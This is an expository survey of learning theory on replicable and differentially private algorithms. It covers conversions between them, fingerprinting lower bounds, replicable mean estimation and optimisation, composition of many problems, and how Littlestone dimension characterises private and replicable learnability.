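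The exponential mechanism normally hides a change to one record. Bun and colleagues set its sensitivity to the size of these fluctuations, so that it hides a change to all the records. Its errors are about √t/ε votes, ignoring logarithms, which is small compared with t if t is well above 1/ε². This takes about n/ε² examples in total, times logarithmic factors in 1/ε and 1/δ.

Several good strings may have different canonical outputs, so two runs of this procedure can still return different answers. Correlated sampling can make the runs agree.

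Banihashem and colleagues use this round trip to solve k problems together replicably with only about k times the data for one. They convert each replicable algorithm into a perfectly generalizing one, run them all on the same data, and apply correlated sampling to the combined output. Combining k perfectly generalizing algorithms, each with parameter ε, gives a parameter of only about ε√k, as in the composition of private algorithms. Each can therefore have ε of about ρ/√k, which requires n/ε², or nk/ρ², examples. The δ values add up, so each must be tiny.

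### Converting to replicability and back

Converting a private algorithm into a replicable one and then back into a private one can greatly reduce δ. With subsampling alone, lowering δ from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁰ would take 10²⁰ times as much data. The voting reduction instead turns the replicable algorithm into a private one whose δ comes only from the rule that counts the votes.

Given an algorithm with ε = 0.1 and a δ that is already below a suitable power of 1/n, Bun and colleagues reach any smaller ε and δ with

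n² · O(log(1/δ) · log(1/β)/ε + log²(1/β))

examples, where β is the original failure probability. Squaring δ, as in the change from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁰, at most doubles this number. Bun, Livni and Moran had asked for an explicit procedure of this kind for PAC learning. Until then, researchers could only show that a learner with a smaller δ must exist.

The round trip can also turn a private learner for the realizable setting into one for the agnostic setting, where no classifier in the class need be perfect. Bun and colleagues first make the learner replicable and then adapt a method that Max Hopkins and colleagues published in 2022:

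1. Draw a set of points without labels, and label them in every way that the class allows.
2. Run the replicable learner on every labelling with the same random bits.
3. Test the resulting classifiers on fresh labelled examples, and discard those with an error rate well above the lowest.
4. Repeat the first three steps on new data, and replicably find a classifier that appears in many of the resulting lists.
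5. Make the whole procedure private by voting.

One of the labellings comes from the best classifier in the class, so the learner is in the realizable setting for that labelling. With good random bits, the learner returns the same accurate classifier for this labelling on most samples, so that classifier keeps appearing in the lists. If the learner were not replicable, every list might contain a different accurate classifier, and none would appear more often than the others.

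The lists can be very long. Thresholds can label 100 temperatures in only 101 ways, but a richer class may allow up to 2^100 labellings. To find the recurring classifier in a finite set of possible classifiers, Bun and colleagues use a random cut-off and a random order, as in their method for finite classes. The number of lists needed grows only with a power of the logarithm of the list length. If the original private learner uses n examples, the agnostic learner needs at most about n⁶/α², ignoring logarithmic factors.

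An earlier conversion by Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer needs fewer examples in some cases, but the number it needs depends on the VC dimension. The round trip avoids this dependence, which helps when the points come from a restricted family of distributions, because learning may then take far fewer examples than a bound based on the VC dimension would give.

### Infinitely many possible outputs

The basic version of correlated sampling picks outputs uniformly, which is impossible when there are infinitely many of them. In *Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms*, Kalavasis and colleagues found a version that works whenever the data come from a countable domain, such as the set of all finite strings of text.

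They call an algorithm ρ-*total variation indistinguishable* if, for every distribution D,

E[d_TV(A(S), A(S′))] ≤ ρ,

where d_TV is the total variation distance between the output distributions on two independent samples S and S′. This is close to perfect generalization with ε = 0. Unlike replicability, it does not depend on how the algorithm uses its random bits. In the coin example, adding shared noise and correlated sampling give each laboratory the same output distribution, but the laboratories agree far more often with correlated sampling.

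Every ρ-replicable algorithm is also ρ-total variation indistinguishable. Conversely, Kalavasis and colleagues show that, for countable domains, any ρ-total variation indistinguishable algorithm can be converted into a 2ρ/(1 + ρ)-replicable one with the same output distribution on every dataset. The increase from ρ to 2ρ/(1 + ρ) is the usual loss from correlated sampling.

A countable domain has only countably many datasets of size n. Kalavasis and colleagues number these datasets and mix the algorithm's output distributions on them, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The mixture gives positive probability to every output that the algorithm returns with positive probability on some dataset, and it does not depend on anyone's sample. Both laboratories can therefore draw the outputs for their shared list from it.

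For each output, each laboratory then divides its own probability by the mixture's and compares this ratio with the height. No single upper limit on the ratios works for every dataset, so the heights can't come from a fixed interval. Instead, the laboratories use the shared bits to scatter points over all positive heights and times (a Poisson process), and each returns the output of the earliest point whose height is below its own ratio for that output.

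Blanc and colleagues combine a conversion of this kind with voting. They show that any algorithm can be made private if its output distributions on independent samples are within a small enough constant of each other on average.

Kalavasis and colleagues get from privacy to indistinguishability by a route that works only for PAC learning. If a class has a private learner, its Littlestone dimension is finite, and every class with finite Littlestone dimension has a globally stable learner. The replicable heavy-hitters algorithm can then collect that learner's most frequent outputs, and a replicable learner for finite classes can choose an accurate one from the list. This works for any domain, including uncountable ones, but it uses the private learner only to show that the Littlestone dimension is finite. No part of the private learner appears in the final algorithm.

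The sample bound can be as large as a tower of exponentials, 2^(2^(2^...)), whose height grows with the private learner's sample size n, given the bound on the Littlestone dimension that Kalavasis and colleagues used. A tower of five 2s is a number with almost 20,000 digits. The conversion through max-information needs only about n² examples, but it requires a finite set of possible outputs.

Bun and colleagues left open whether every perfectly generalizing algorithm with infinitely many possible outputs has a replicable counterpart. Banihashem and colleagues still assume finitely many possible outputs in their 2026 results. They consider this a mild restriction, because an algorithm can usually round its outputs to a finite grid.

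Rounding does not help when the outputs have no natural notion of closeness. Bun and colleagues suggest that finding an item that appears in many lists, the problem from their agnostic conversion, may be an exception. Private algorithms can solve it efficiently even if there are infinitely many possible items. In that case, the data that known replicable algorithms need grows polynomially with the length of the lists, whereas it grows as a power of the logarithm of that length when the set of items is finite.

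## How much extra data do replicability and its conversions cost?

Converting a private algorithm that uses n records into a replicable one takes about n² records. For some tasks, no replicable algorithm can use far fewer, so no general conversion can avoid this squaring. Bun and colleagues prove this for an extension of the coin task, in which each record contains one flip of each of d independent coins and the algorithm estimates every coin's bias to within a small constant such as 0.01.

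### Ten thousand coins

Without any constraint, the algorithm can return the d averages. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that any of them is off by more than α is at most 2d · e^(−2nα²), so n only needs to be of order log d.

Differential privacy requires hiding a change to any one example, which can change all d flips in it. This moves each average by up to 1/n, and the whole list by up to √d/n in Euclidean distance. Gaussian noise of about √d/n in each average can hide the change. To keep that noise below a constant, n has to be of order √d.

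Replicability involves a whole new sample, which moves each average by about 1/√n and the list by about √(d/n). Adding Gaussian noise of constant size to each average can mask this change once n is well above d, and correlated sampling then gives both laboratories the same noisy list. For 10,000 coins, ignoring constants and smaller factors, each coin needs about 9 flips without constraints, 100 with privacy and 10,000 with replicability.

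### Fingerprinting

The lower bounds for privacy and replicability both rest on the fact that an accurate answer leans towards the sample that produced it. Record heads as 1 and tails as −1, and let p_j be the true mean of coin j, which the proof draws uniformly from −1 to 1. If the algorithm returns a_j for coin j, and x_ij is the i-th flip of that coin, define the score

Z = Σ_j a_j · Σ_i (x_ij − p_j).

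The inner sum measures how far above their mean the flips of coin j came out by chance. Z is large if the answers tend to be too high for the coins whose flips came out high.

Suppose the algorithm returns the plain averages. Coin j then adds 1 − p_j² to the score on average, however many flips there are, so 10,000 coins give a score of about 6,667. If we keep the same answers but compute the score with a fresh sample, it averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 370 when each coin is flipped 100 times. A score near 6,667 therefore identifies the original sample. With a million flips of each coin, the standard deviation is about 36,500, so the score reveals very little about which sample the algorithm used.

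The *fingerprinting lemma* extends this to every accurate estimator. For any function f of one coin's m flips, with values between −1 and 1,

E[f(x) · Σ_i (x_i − p) + 2|f(x) − x̄|] ≥ 1/3,

where x̄ is the average of the flips. If f stays close to x̄, the second term is small, so the first must be large. Adding up the coins, Bun and colleagues find that any sufficiently accurate algorithm has an expected score of at least d/10 on its own sample. On a fresh sample, the score is a sum of dm uncorrelated terms with mean 0, and its average size is at most 2√(dm).

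If the algorithm is perfectly generalizing, its output distribution is nearly the same for both samples, so the two scores must be similar in size. Hence d is at most of order √(dm), so m is at least of order d.

Privacy gives a weaker bound because it only limits the effect of changing one example. The score is a sum of m parts, one for each example, and the average part is at least d/(10m). If we replace an example before running the algorithm, the output no longer depends on the old example, and that example's part of the score is about √d in size. Privacy keeps the two cases close, so d/m is at most of order √d, and m must be at least of order √d.

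Bun and colleagues can't apply the argument directly to a ρ-replicable algorithm. Two runs may return completely different answers with probability ρ, and the score can then be as large as order dm, so the expected scores could differ by order ρdm, far more than d. Converting the algorithm into a perfectly generalizing one with δ of about 1/m³ solves this problem and increases the sample size by only logarithmic factors.

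The proof shows how the amount of data needed grows, but its constants are too weak for practical use. Even for perfectly generalizing algorithms, the inequalities only give a lower bound on m of about d/22,000, which is less than one flip when d is 10,000.

### Learning with and without noisy labels

The same argument gives a lower bound for agnostic learning. A class of VC dimension d can label some set of d points in every possible way. We give each of these points its own coin, and create a labelled example by picking a point at random and flipping its coin to choose the label. The best classifier gives every point its more likely label, so an accurate learner must learn which way the clearly biased coins lean.

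A second fingerprinting argument shows that doing this replicably still takes about d flips of each coin. Each labelled example supplies only one flip of one coin, so a replicable agnostic learner needs at least about d² examples, up to logarithmic factors, for *every* class of VC dimension d. With d = 100, that is about 10,000 examples, compared with about 100 for an ordinary learner, ignoring constants. The bound is for a constant accuracy, and Bun and colleagues left open how it depends on α.

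If the class consists of all 2^d labellings of d points, log|H| is of order d, so the replicable learner for finite classes nearly matches this bound. The sample size is quadratic in d because two runs must return identical classifiers. According to *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025), it is only linear in d if two runs have to agree with high probability on any given point.

In the realizable setting, every point has one correct label, so a single example is enough to determine a point's label, and the learner doesn't have to estimate how likely each label is. The replicable learner for finite classes then needs a number of examples proportional to 1/α, as ordinary and private learners do. Converting a private learner into a replicable one would take more data than necessary, with the number of examples proportional to 1/α².

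The (log|H|)^(3/2) lower bound of Larsen and colleagues shows that, for some classes, replicability still requires more extra data as the class grows. But a small ρ may require less extra data than it does for coins. Their algorithm for these classes needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ρ, and they cautiously conjecture that this is possible for every finite class.

### The shape of rounding cells

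The amount of extra data needed to estimate a mean replicably in d dimensions depends on how we measure the error. Hopkins and colleagues explain this through the geometry of rounding. Once we fix the random bits, most mean vectors have a canonical output, and the vectors that share an output form a cell. With m examples, no algorithm can reliably distinguish means that are closer than about 1/√m. Two runs therefore often disagree, or return an inaccurate answer, when the true mean is within about that distance of a boundary between cells.

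This layer can fill at most a fraction of order ρ of the space. The fraction it fills is about 1/√m times the ratio of a cell's surface area to its volume, so the best cells have little surface area relative to their volume.

Suppose the estimate must be within Euclidean distance ε of the mean. Then every cell must fit inside a ball of radius about ε, so its surface-to-volume ratio is at least about d/ε, the ratio for the ball. This means d/(ε√m) can be at most of order ρ, so m must be at least of order d²/(ε²ρ²). If instead each coordinate may be off by ε, a cell can reach √d · ε from its centre. The ratio can then fall to √d/ε, so m can fall to order d/(ε²ρ²).

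Rounding each coordinate separately divides the space into cubes, which have too much surface for their volume. If the allowed error is ε in each coordinate, the cubes can have sides of about ε, and their ratio of surface area to volume is of order d/ε. A Euclidean error of ε requires sides of about ε/√d, which raises the ratio to order d^(3/2)/ε.

| Method | Error at most ε in every coordinate | Euclidean error at most ε |
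|---|---|---|
| Ordinary estimation | log d/ε² | d/ε² |
| Replicable, with cubes | d²/(ε²ρ²) | d³/(ε²ρ²) |
| Replicable, with the best cells | d/(ε²ρ²) | d²/(ε²ρ²) |

These figures leave out constants and some logarithmic factors. Hopkins and colleagues also prove the converse, that anyone with a good division of space into cells can build a replicable estimator from it. The estimator rotates and shifts the cells at random before rounding. The averages from two samples are about √(d/m) apart, but because the rotation is random, they differ by only about 1/√m in the direction of a nearby boundary.

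Mathematicians have known how to fill space with nearly ball-like cells since the 1950s, but every known method takes exponential time to find the cell that contains a given point. For Euclidean error, the best efficient method improves on the d³ rate for cubes by less than a factor of log d. Hopkins and colleagues show that a single exponential-time precomputation can make each later lookup fast, but it produces an exponentially large table.

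The problem is easier when testers can choose which coins to flip. Suppose an epidemiologist wants to know which of d diseases are common. After a few tests for each disease, the prevalence of most will be clearly above or below a random cut-off, so later patients only need tests for the doubtful ones. This takes about d² single tests in total, as many as giving all d tests to d patients, and the algorithm is efficient.

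### Optimisation

Many learning methods choose parameters that minimise an average loss. *Replicable Machine Learning* (Arora and Zhang, 2026) studies how close a replicable method can come to the lowest possible loss on new data. If the loss changes at a bounded rate as the parameters change, the exponential mechanism with correlated sampling comes within order 1/√n of that minimum. This is the best possible rate for such losses in general, but the method takes exponential time.

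Arora and Zhang's efficient methods need more data. For *strongly convex* losses, which curve upwards in every direction, the minimisers for two samples are close together, and random rounding can send them to the same point. The excess loss is then of order √d/(ρ√n), up to logarithmic factors. For general convex losses, the minimisers can be far apart, so they add a penalty on large parameters, and the excess loss shrinks at the slower rate of n^(−1/4). A heavier penalty brings the minimisers closer together but moves them away from the true optimum.

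The exponential-time method needs on the order of 10,000 examples to reach an excess loss of 0.01, while a method with rate n^(−1/4) needs on the order of 100 million. Arora and Zhang take this gap as evidence of a fundamental trade-off between data and computing time. But the slower rates are those of particular algorithms, and an efficient algorithm that needs less data may exist.

### Solving many problems with one sample

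Estimating many coins is a special case of *composition*. Suppose we have k problems, each with a replicable algorithm that uses n examples when ρ is a small constant such as 0.01. How many examples do we need to solve all k problems together with the same replicability?

The simplest approach is to run all k algorithms on the same data. If each is ρ-replicable, the probability that at least one answer changes is at most kρ. This bound can't be improved much in general. For example, with 100 unrelated problems and ρ = 0.01, at least one answer changes about 63% of the time. Each algorithm therefore needs a replicability parameter of order 1/k, as with statistical queries, so the total is about nk² examples.

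Bun and colleagues pointed out a second route, through privacy. The voting reduction turns each algorithm into an ε-private one with about n/ε examples. When the private algorithms are combined, ε can be about 1/√k for each, so n√k examples are enough to solve all the problems privately. Converting the combined algorithm back into a replicable one squares this number, which gives n²k. With n = 1,000 and k = 100, the first route takes about 10 million examples and the second 100 million. The second is better only if k is larger than n.

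Bun and colleagues asked whether nk examples (100,000 here) could be enough. Banihashem and colleagues proved that they are, up to logarithmic factors, for problems that are fixed in advance and have finitely many possible outputs. Their method synchronises all the answers at once instead of one at a time.

To see why this helps, suppose that each of 100 independent problems has a yes-or-no answer, and that the algorithm for each returns "yes" with probability 0.5 on the first laboratory's sample and 0.505 on the second's. If the laboratories synchronise each answer separately, using separate random bits for each problem, their answers to any one problem differ with probability at least 0.005, and they differ on at least one problem at least 39% of the time. But the total variation distance between the distributions of the two whole lists is only about 0.04, because the number of yeses averages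 50 in one and 50.5 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5. Correlated sampling on whole lists therefore makes them differ at most 8% of the time.

A small total variation distance for each problem would not guarantee this. Suppose each algorithm returns a special answer with probability 0.005 on the first sample and never on the second. The distance for each problem is again 0.005, but the first list contains a special answer 39% of the time, so the distance between the lists is 0.39. Perfect generalization rules out this case, apart from a tiny δ, because it limits the ratio between the two probabilities. The logarithms of these ratios partly cancel across problems, so k algorithms with parameter ε have a combined parameter of about ε√k.

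If each algorithm has an ε of about ρ/√k, the total is about nk/ρ² examples. If the problems need different numbers of examples n₁, ..., n_k, Banihashem and colleagues give the easier problems a smaller ε, so that all the algorithms use the same sample size. The total is then about (n₁ + ... + n_k)/ρ². For one problem that needs a million examples and 99 that need 1,000 each, the total is about 1.1 million/ρ² instead of 100 million/ρ².

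The method increases the failure probability from β₀ for each of k problems to about k√β₀ for all of them together, up to a logarithmic factor. To keep the total at 1% for 100 problems, β₀ has to be around 10⁻⁸ or a little less. In many problems, the number of examples grows only logarithmically in 1/β₀, so making β₀ this small takes a manageable number of extra examples.

### When each answer must come before the next problem

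In privacy, the √k saving also applies when an analyst chooses each algorithm after seeing the earlier answers. Banihashem and colleagues prove the same for perfectly generalizing algorithms. This is less obvious because the records may no longer be independent given an earlier output. Their proof compares the real answers with simulated ones that depend only on the population. The simulated answers contain no information about the sample, so the next algorithm's guarantee still applies. With the real answers, the probability that the sample is one on which this guarantee fails is nearly as small.

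Replicability loses the saving when the algorithm must answer each problem before the next one arrives, because correlated sampling has to draw all the answers together. Banihashem and colleagues study this setting as a game with k rounds. In each round, an adversary announces a problem and may choose a new distribution, and the algorithm draws fresh examples and answers. They prove that the algorithm needs about nk² examples per round to keep all k answers the same across two runs. Running each round with replicability parameter ρ/k uses about this many examples, so the bound is tight up to logarithmic factors.

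The adversary in their proof never uses the earlier answers. In every round, it presents a new coin whose probability of heads is 1/2 − τ, 1/2 + τ or a random value in between, each with probability 1/3. The algorithm must decide whether the coin favours tails or heads, and either answer is acceptable for a value in between. Deciding this for one coin takes n flips, where n is of order 1/τ². If an algorithm that uses m flips is usually right, then even with its random bits fixed, two runs on independent flips disagree with probability at least of order √(n/m). Over k rounds, the disagreements add up to about k√(n/m), and keeping this small requires m to be of order nk².

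This argument has a gap. The bound for one coin compares two runs of the same algorithm, but two runs that have agreed so far have still drawn different flips. The algorithm may use those earlier flips when it answers the next question, so the two runs may in effect be using different algorithms in the next round.

Banihashem and colleagues close the gap with a *phantom run*, a third run that exists only in the proof. It has the same history as run 2 but gets its own new flips in the current round. The bound for one coin applies to run 2 and the phantom run, so they disagree with probability at least p. Whenever they disagree, at least one of them disagrees with run 1. Both are equally likely to do so, because they have the same history and their new flips come from the same coin. Run 1 and run 2 therefore disagree in that round with probability at least p/2.

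A hypothetical third run also helps show that replicable algorithms can ignore irrelevant details of their data. For coin flips, only the number of heads carries information about p, so the order is irrelevant. Suppose we shuffle the flips with shared random bits before giving them to a ρ-replicable algorithm. Each shuffled sample, on its own, has the same distribution as a fresh one. So with probability at most ρ, the output on it differs from the output of a third run on an independent sample. Two runs on shuffled samples can differ only if at least one of them differs from the third run, so the new algorithm is 2ρ-replicable. It needs no extra data and is just as accurate.

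## Which classes of functions can be learned privately or replicably?

The replicable learner for finite classes needs more examples as log|H| grows, so it doesn't work for infinite classes. Some infinite classes still have private and replicable learners, but others have neither with any amount of data, even though they are easy to learn in the ordinary PAC sense.

A class of binary functions has an approximately private PAC learner if and only if its *Littlestone dimension* is finite. The same condition is necessary and sufficient for a replicable PAC learner, for a globally stable learner in the realizable setting, and for an online learner.

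### Mistake trees

In *online learning*, an adversary chooses the examples instead of drawing them from a distribution. In each round the adversary shows the learner a point, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary reveals the correct one. In the realizable version, some function in the class must fit all the revealed labels, but the adversary doesn't have to choose that function in advance. In 1987 Nick Littlestone determined how many mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner.

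Take the thresholds on three temperatures: 10, 20 and 30 degrees. There are four of them, because the threshold can be at any of the three temperatures or above them all. The adversary first asks about 20 degrees and reveals whichever label the learner did not predict. It then asks about 10 degrees if that label was 1 and about 30 degrees if it was 0, and again contradicts the learner. Some threshold fits the revealed labels in every case:

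| Label of 20° | Next question | Its label | Threshold that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° | 1 | 10° |
| 1 | 10° | 0 | 20° |
| 0 | 30° | 1 | 30° |
| 0 | 30° | 0 | Above 30° |

The questions form a *mistake tree* of depth 2, with a point at each fork and one branch for each label. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of the deepest complete mistake tree in which, for every path from top to bottom, some function in the class assigns the labels along that path to its points.

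Each path needs its own function, so the dimension is at most log₂|H|. N ordered points have N + 1 thresholds, and an adversary who always asks about the middle of the remaining range can force ⌊log₂(N + 1)⌋ mistakes, the most this limit allows. For a million temperatures, that is 19 mistakes. On the real line, there is always another temperature between the highest one labelled 0 and the lowest one labelled 1, so the adversary never runs out of questions and the dimension is infinite. It is also infinite for thresholds on the whole numbers, because they include thresholds on N points for every N.

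Yet all these classes have a VC dimension of only 1. An ordinary learner can return the lowest temperature labelled 1 in its sample, and with 29 random examples its error is at most 10% with probability 95%. Random examples seldom fall in the narrow gap that an adversary would aim for.

An infinite class can also have a small Littlestone dimension. A *point function* equals 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. A learner that predicts 0 until it is wrong knows the function after one mistake, so the class of point functions has dimension 1. Another example is the class of functions that equal 1 on a non-vertical line in the plane and 0 elsewhere. After two mistakes, the learner knows two points on the line, which determine it, so the dimension is 2. Bun, Livni and Moran note that classes defined by polynomial equations of bounded degree always have finite dimension, whereas inequalities,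 such as those that define thresholds and half-planes, can make it infinite.

The best online learner keeps track of the functions that fit all the labels seen so far. For each new point, it groups these functions by the label they give and predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. If the remaining functions have dimension d, the two groups can't both have dimension d, because joining their trees under the new point would make a tree of depth d + 1. A mistake therefore leaves the learner with a group of dimension at most d − 1. Starting from dimension d, it makes at most d mistakes, and after d mistakes only one function remains.

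### Every class of large dimension contains thresholds

Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018), in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension*, proved that an approximately private learner for a class of Littlestone dimension d needs at least order log* d examples. The function log* counts how many times one must take the base-2 logarithm of a number to reach 1 or less. It is 4 for 65,536 and 5 for 2^65,536. It grows extremely slowly but without limit, so a class of infinite Littlestone dimension has no approximately private learner.

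The proof first finds thresholds inside the class. A class contains k thresholds if it has functions h₁, ..., h_k and there are points x₁, ..., x_k such that h_i answers 1 at x_j exactly when i ≤ j. To find them, start with a deep mistake tree for the class:

1. Pick any function h in the class, and colour each fork of the tree by the label that h gives its point.
2. Find a smaller tree inside it, about half as deep, with forks of only one colour. (It may skip levels of the original.) A simple Ramsey theorem for trees guarantees that one exists. Suppose its colour is 1, and let x be the point at its top.
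3. Keep only the part of the smaller tree below x on the side labelled 0 and the functions that label x with 0. Repeat the procedure with these.

The function h equals 1 at x and at every point picked later, while every function picked later equals 0 at x. The chosen functions therefore behave like thresholds on the chosen points. The depth roughly halves each round, so there are about log₂ d rounds. If the colours vary, we can keep only the rounds with the more common colour, which loses at most half of them. A more careful argument gives ⌊log₂ d⌋ thresholds.

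The converse is easier to prove, because binary search over k thresholds gives a tree of depth ⌊log₂ k⌋. The two directions together show that a class has infinite Littlestone dimension exactly when it contains arbitrarily many thresholds. Saharon Shelah proved this equivalence in 1978, nine years before Littlestone's paper, in model theory, a branch of logic with its own concept of stability. A formula is stable in that sense exactly when the corresponding class has finite Littlestone dimension.

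Thresholds still look like thresholds if points and functions exchange roles, so this exchange can't make a finite dimension infinite. Hatami and Lalov (2026), in *Littlestone Dimension and Its Dual*, show that if the exchanged class has dimension d, the original has dimension at most 1.5 · 9^d. (ChatGPT produced the proof when Yuval Filmus gave it a draft of the paper with a weaker bound.)

*Partial* classes, whose functions may be undefined at some points, can lack a private learner even when they contain only a bounded number of thresholds. *Ramsey Theorems for Trees and a General 'Private Learning Implies Online Learning' (2024)* gives an example. Private learning still requires finite Littlestone dimension for partial classes and for classes with more than two labels. The paper left open whether finite dimension is also enough for partial classes.

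### Why private learning of thresholds needs log* N examples

A learner for the whole class must also work when the data come from the points x₁, ..., x_k and one of the functions h₁, ..., h_k labels them. It remains to show that learning N thresholds privately takes at least order log* N examples. Bun, Nissim and colleagues (2015) had proved this in *Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions* for *proper* learners, which must return a function from the class. The proof by Alon and colleagues covers learners that may return any function, so it can't rely on the form of the learned classifier. It assumes ε = 0.1 and δ at most of order 1/(m² log m), where m is the number of examples.

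The first step is to find a large subset of the points on which the learner behaves predictably, which exists if N is large enough. Consider samples of m different points from this subset in which the lower half have label 0 and the upper half have label 1. The probability that the learned classifier outputs 1 at a new point x in the subset depends only on how many sample points lie below x, up to an error of about 1/(100m).

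To find this subset, we give each set of m + 1 points a colour. We leave out one point, train on the rest, and record the rounded probability of the answer 1 at the missing point. Repeating this for each point gives a list of m + 1 numbers, which is the set's colour. There are finitely many colours, so by Ramsey's theorem, all sets of m + 1 points within some large subset of the N points have the same colour. N may have to be as large as a tower of about m exponentials for this to work, which is where log* comes from.

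Let p_i be the probability that the learner answers 1 when i sample points lie below x. An accurate learner usually answers 0 among the low points and 1 among the high ones, so p_i must rise from about 1/3 or less to about 2/3 or more. Therefore, for some i, p_i must exceed p_(i−1) by at least 1/(4m).

Privacy rules out such a jump if there are too many points. If the i-th point of the sample moves through K positions between its neighbours while the other points stay fixed, the jump moves with it. Anyone who ran the learner D times on the sample, with D of order m² log m, could then find the point by binary search, because the share of classifiers that answer 1 at a given position shows which side of it the point is on. If the point is at position j, this search finds j with probability at least 2/3.

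All these samples differ in just one record, so even if the point is somewhere else, D runs of a private learner must lead the search to position j with probability at least about ½ · e^(−0.1D). This holds for each of the K positions, and the probabilities add up to at most 1, so K is at most about 2e^(0.1D). Combining this with the size of the subset from Ramsey's theorem gives log* N ≤ m + log* m + O(1), so m must be at least of order log* N.

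The bound is a small constant for any number of points that a computer could store, so it has little practical effect. It matters when there are infinitely many points, because then no finite number of examples is enough.

### What this means for replicability and uniform stability

Voting turns any replicable learner into a private one, with the privacy parameter δ as small as we like. Thresholds on the real line have no private learner, so they have no replicable learner. For example, no learner can ensure that two laboratories with the same random seed and a million measurements each will usually agree on an accurate threshold for every possible distribution of temperatures.

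A random grid solves the coin problem but not the threshold problem, because the two measure error differently. For the coin, the error is the distance between the estimate and p, so one cell width works for every coin. For a threshold, the error is the probability that a point falls between the estimated and true thresholds. A distribution can put nearly all its points in an interval of length 10⁻⁹, so no cell width works for every distribution. If the laboratories choose the grid from their data, they have to agree on that choice too.

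A thermometer that records 64-bit numbers avoids the problem. It has at most 2^64 different readings, so ln|H| is about 44 and the replicable learner for finite classes applies. Another solution is to require less than identical outputs. Alon and colleagues point out that half-spaces, which divide a space with a flat boundary and include thresholds as a special case, can be learned privately if the data lie at least a certain distance from the boundary.

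Every PAC-learnable class can be learned with uniform stability, because subsampling makes any PAC learner uniformly stable. If the learner runs on n random examples out of m, replacing one example changes the expected loss by at most n/m. With a random 29 of 2,900 temperatures, γ is at most 0.01. Kalavasis and colleagues observe that subsampling also limits the total variation distance between the output distributions on neighbouring datasets. Subsampling alone does not make a learner replicable, or private in any useful sense.

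### A tournament between samples

Alon and colleagues left the converse open. Bun, Livni and Moran proved it by turning an online learner into a globally stable one.

Let the class have dimension d, and run the best online learner on a random sample with labels from an unknown target function c. If the learner makes d mistakes, only c still fits, and it returns exactly c. If this happened on a fixed fraction of samples, the learner would be globally stable. But a random sample may cause few mistakes, and the learner may then return a different function each time. The proof therefore adds made-up examples to force more mistakes:

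1. Draw two independent samples and run the online learner on each. Call the resulting functions f₀ and f₁.
2. If f₀ and f₁ coincide often enough over repeated draws, then one function keeps recurring, and the search is over.
3. Otherwise, pick a point x where f₀ and f₁ differ, and choose a label y for it by flipping a coin.
4. One of the two functions gives x the other label. Add (x, y) to the end of that function's sample, where it forces a mistake. This sample wins the contest, and the proof discards the other.
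5. Produce two winners in this way, extend each with fresh examples, and let them compete in the next round.

Suppose that c is a line in the plane and each sample contains one point of it, a in the first and b in the second. The learner returns the function that is 1 only at a for the first sample, and the function that is 1 only at b for the second. These functions differ at a. If the coin gives a the label 1, which is correct, the new example goes to the second sample, which then has two points of the line, and the learner returns the line. If the label is 0, a false example goes to the first sample, which doesn't help the learner find the line.

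After k rounds, the winning sample contains k forced mistakes. If all the made-up labels are correct, the sample still fits c, so after d rounds the learner has to return c. Either contestant may win, so the proof requires both to have correct labels and the current round's coin flip to be correct too. The probability that all the labels are correct is therefore about half the square of the previous round's. It goes from 1/2 to 1/8 to 1/128, and after d rounds it is about 2^(−2^d), which is tiny but depends only on d. So either c recurs with about this probability in the last round, or some other function had already recurred at least as often in an earlier one.

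That other function must be accurate too. Each run ends with n fresh examples, and the online learner always returns a function that fits them. A function with error α fits n fresh examples with probability at most e^(−αn). So if the learner returns it with probability η, then η ≤ e^(−αn), and its error is at most ln(1/η)/n, which is as small as required when n is large enough.

The round in which a function will recur isn't known in advance, so the learner picks a round at random and stops if the contests use too many examples. For d = 3, there is then a particular function with error at most 0.1 that the learner outputs with probability at least 1/2,048, and the theorem requires about 7 × 10¹⁴ examples. The construction shows that a stable learner exists, but it is far from practical. Moran and Yan (2026), in *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes*, have since reduced the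 number of examples needed for private learning to order d log d.

The same classes can be learned stably, privately and replicably, namely those with finite Littlestone dimension. A replicable learner can be converted into a private one, and a private learner exists only if the Littlestone dimension is finite. Finite dimension in turn gives a globally stable learner, which can be converted into a replicable one. Bun, Livni and Moran also showed that agnostic private learning is possible for the same classes.

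### Two families of stability

Pure privacy is not part of this circle of equivalences. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) explains why by comparing many definitions of stability. Most of these require the output distribution on a typical sample to be close to a reference distribution that does not depend on the sample. In perfect generalization, for example, the reference is Sim_D. The definitions fall into two families, according to whether the reference may depend on the population.

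A class can be learned with global stability or approximate differential privacy exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. The same is true of *mutual-information stability*, which requires the mutual information between the output and the sample to grow more slowly than the sample size. Pradeep, Nachum and Gastpar (2022) proved one direction of this last equivalence in *Finite Littlestone Dimension Implies Finite Information Complexity*. Moran and colleagues also list equivalences for perfect generalization and max-information, but these require the set of possible data points to be finite.

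If one reference distribution has to work for every population, the learnable classes are those with purely private learners. For a purely private learner, the output distribution on one fixed dataset, such as n copies of the same record, can serve as this reference. Every output is at least e^(−εn) times as likely on that dataset as on any other. This argument fails for approximate privacy, because δ allows an output that is likely on one dataset to be impossible on another.

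These equivalences are between classes, so an algorithm that satisfies one definition need not satisfy the other. Moran and colleagues use a learner that draws classifiers from the fixed reference distribution until one fits the whole sample. Its output distribution stays close to the reference, as their definitions require. But the learner is not private, because changing the label of one example can rule out a classifier that was previously a likely output.

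### Representation dimension

*Characterizing the Sample Complexity of Private Learners* (Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer, 2014) showed that a class's *representation dimension* characterizes how many examples are needed to learn it with pure differential privacy. To define this dimension, suppose we write down a list of classifiers before seeing any data, possibly using random bits. For every function in the class and every distribution of points, the list must, with probability at least 3/4, contain a classifier with error at most 1/4. The representation dimension is the natural logarithm of the smallest possible maximum length of such a list, where the maximum is over the random bits.

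If a short list exists, a private learner can draw it and then use the exponential mechanism to choose a classifier from it that makes few errors on the sample. Conversely, we can produce a suitable list by running a purely private learner repeatedly on one fixed dataset of n examples, where the number of runs is a small multiple of e^(εn). Therefore, n must be at least about the representation dimension divided by ε.

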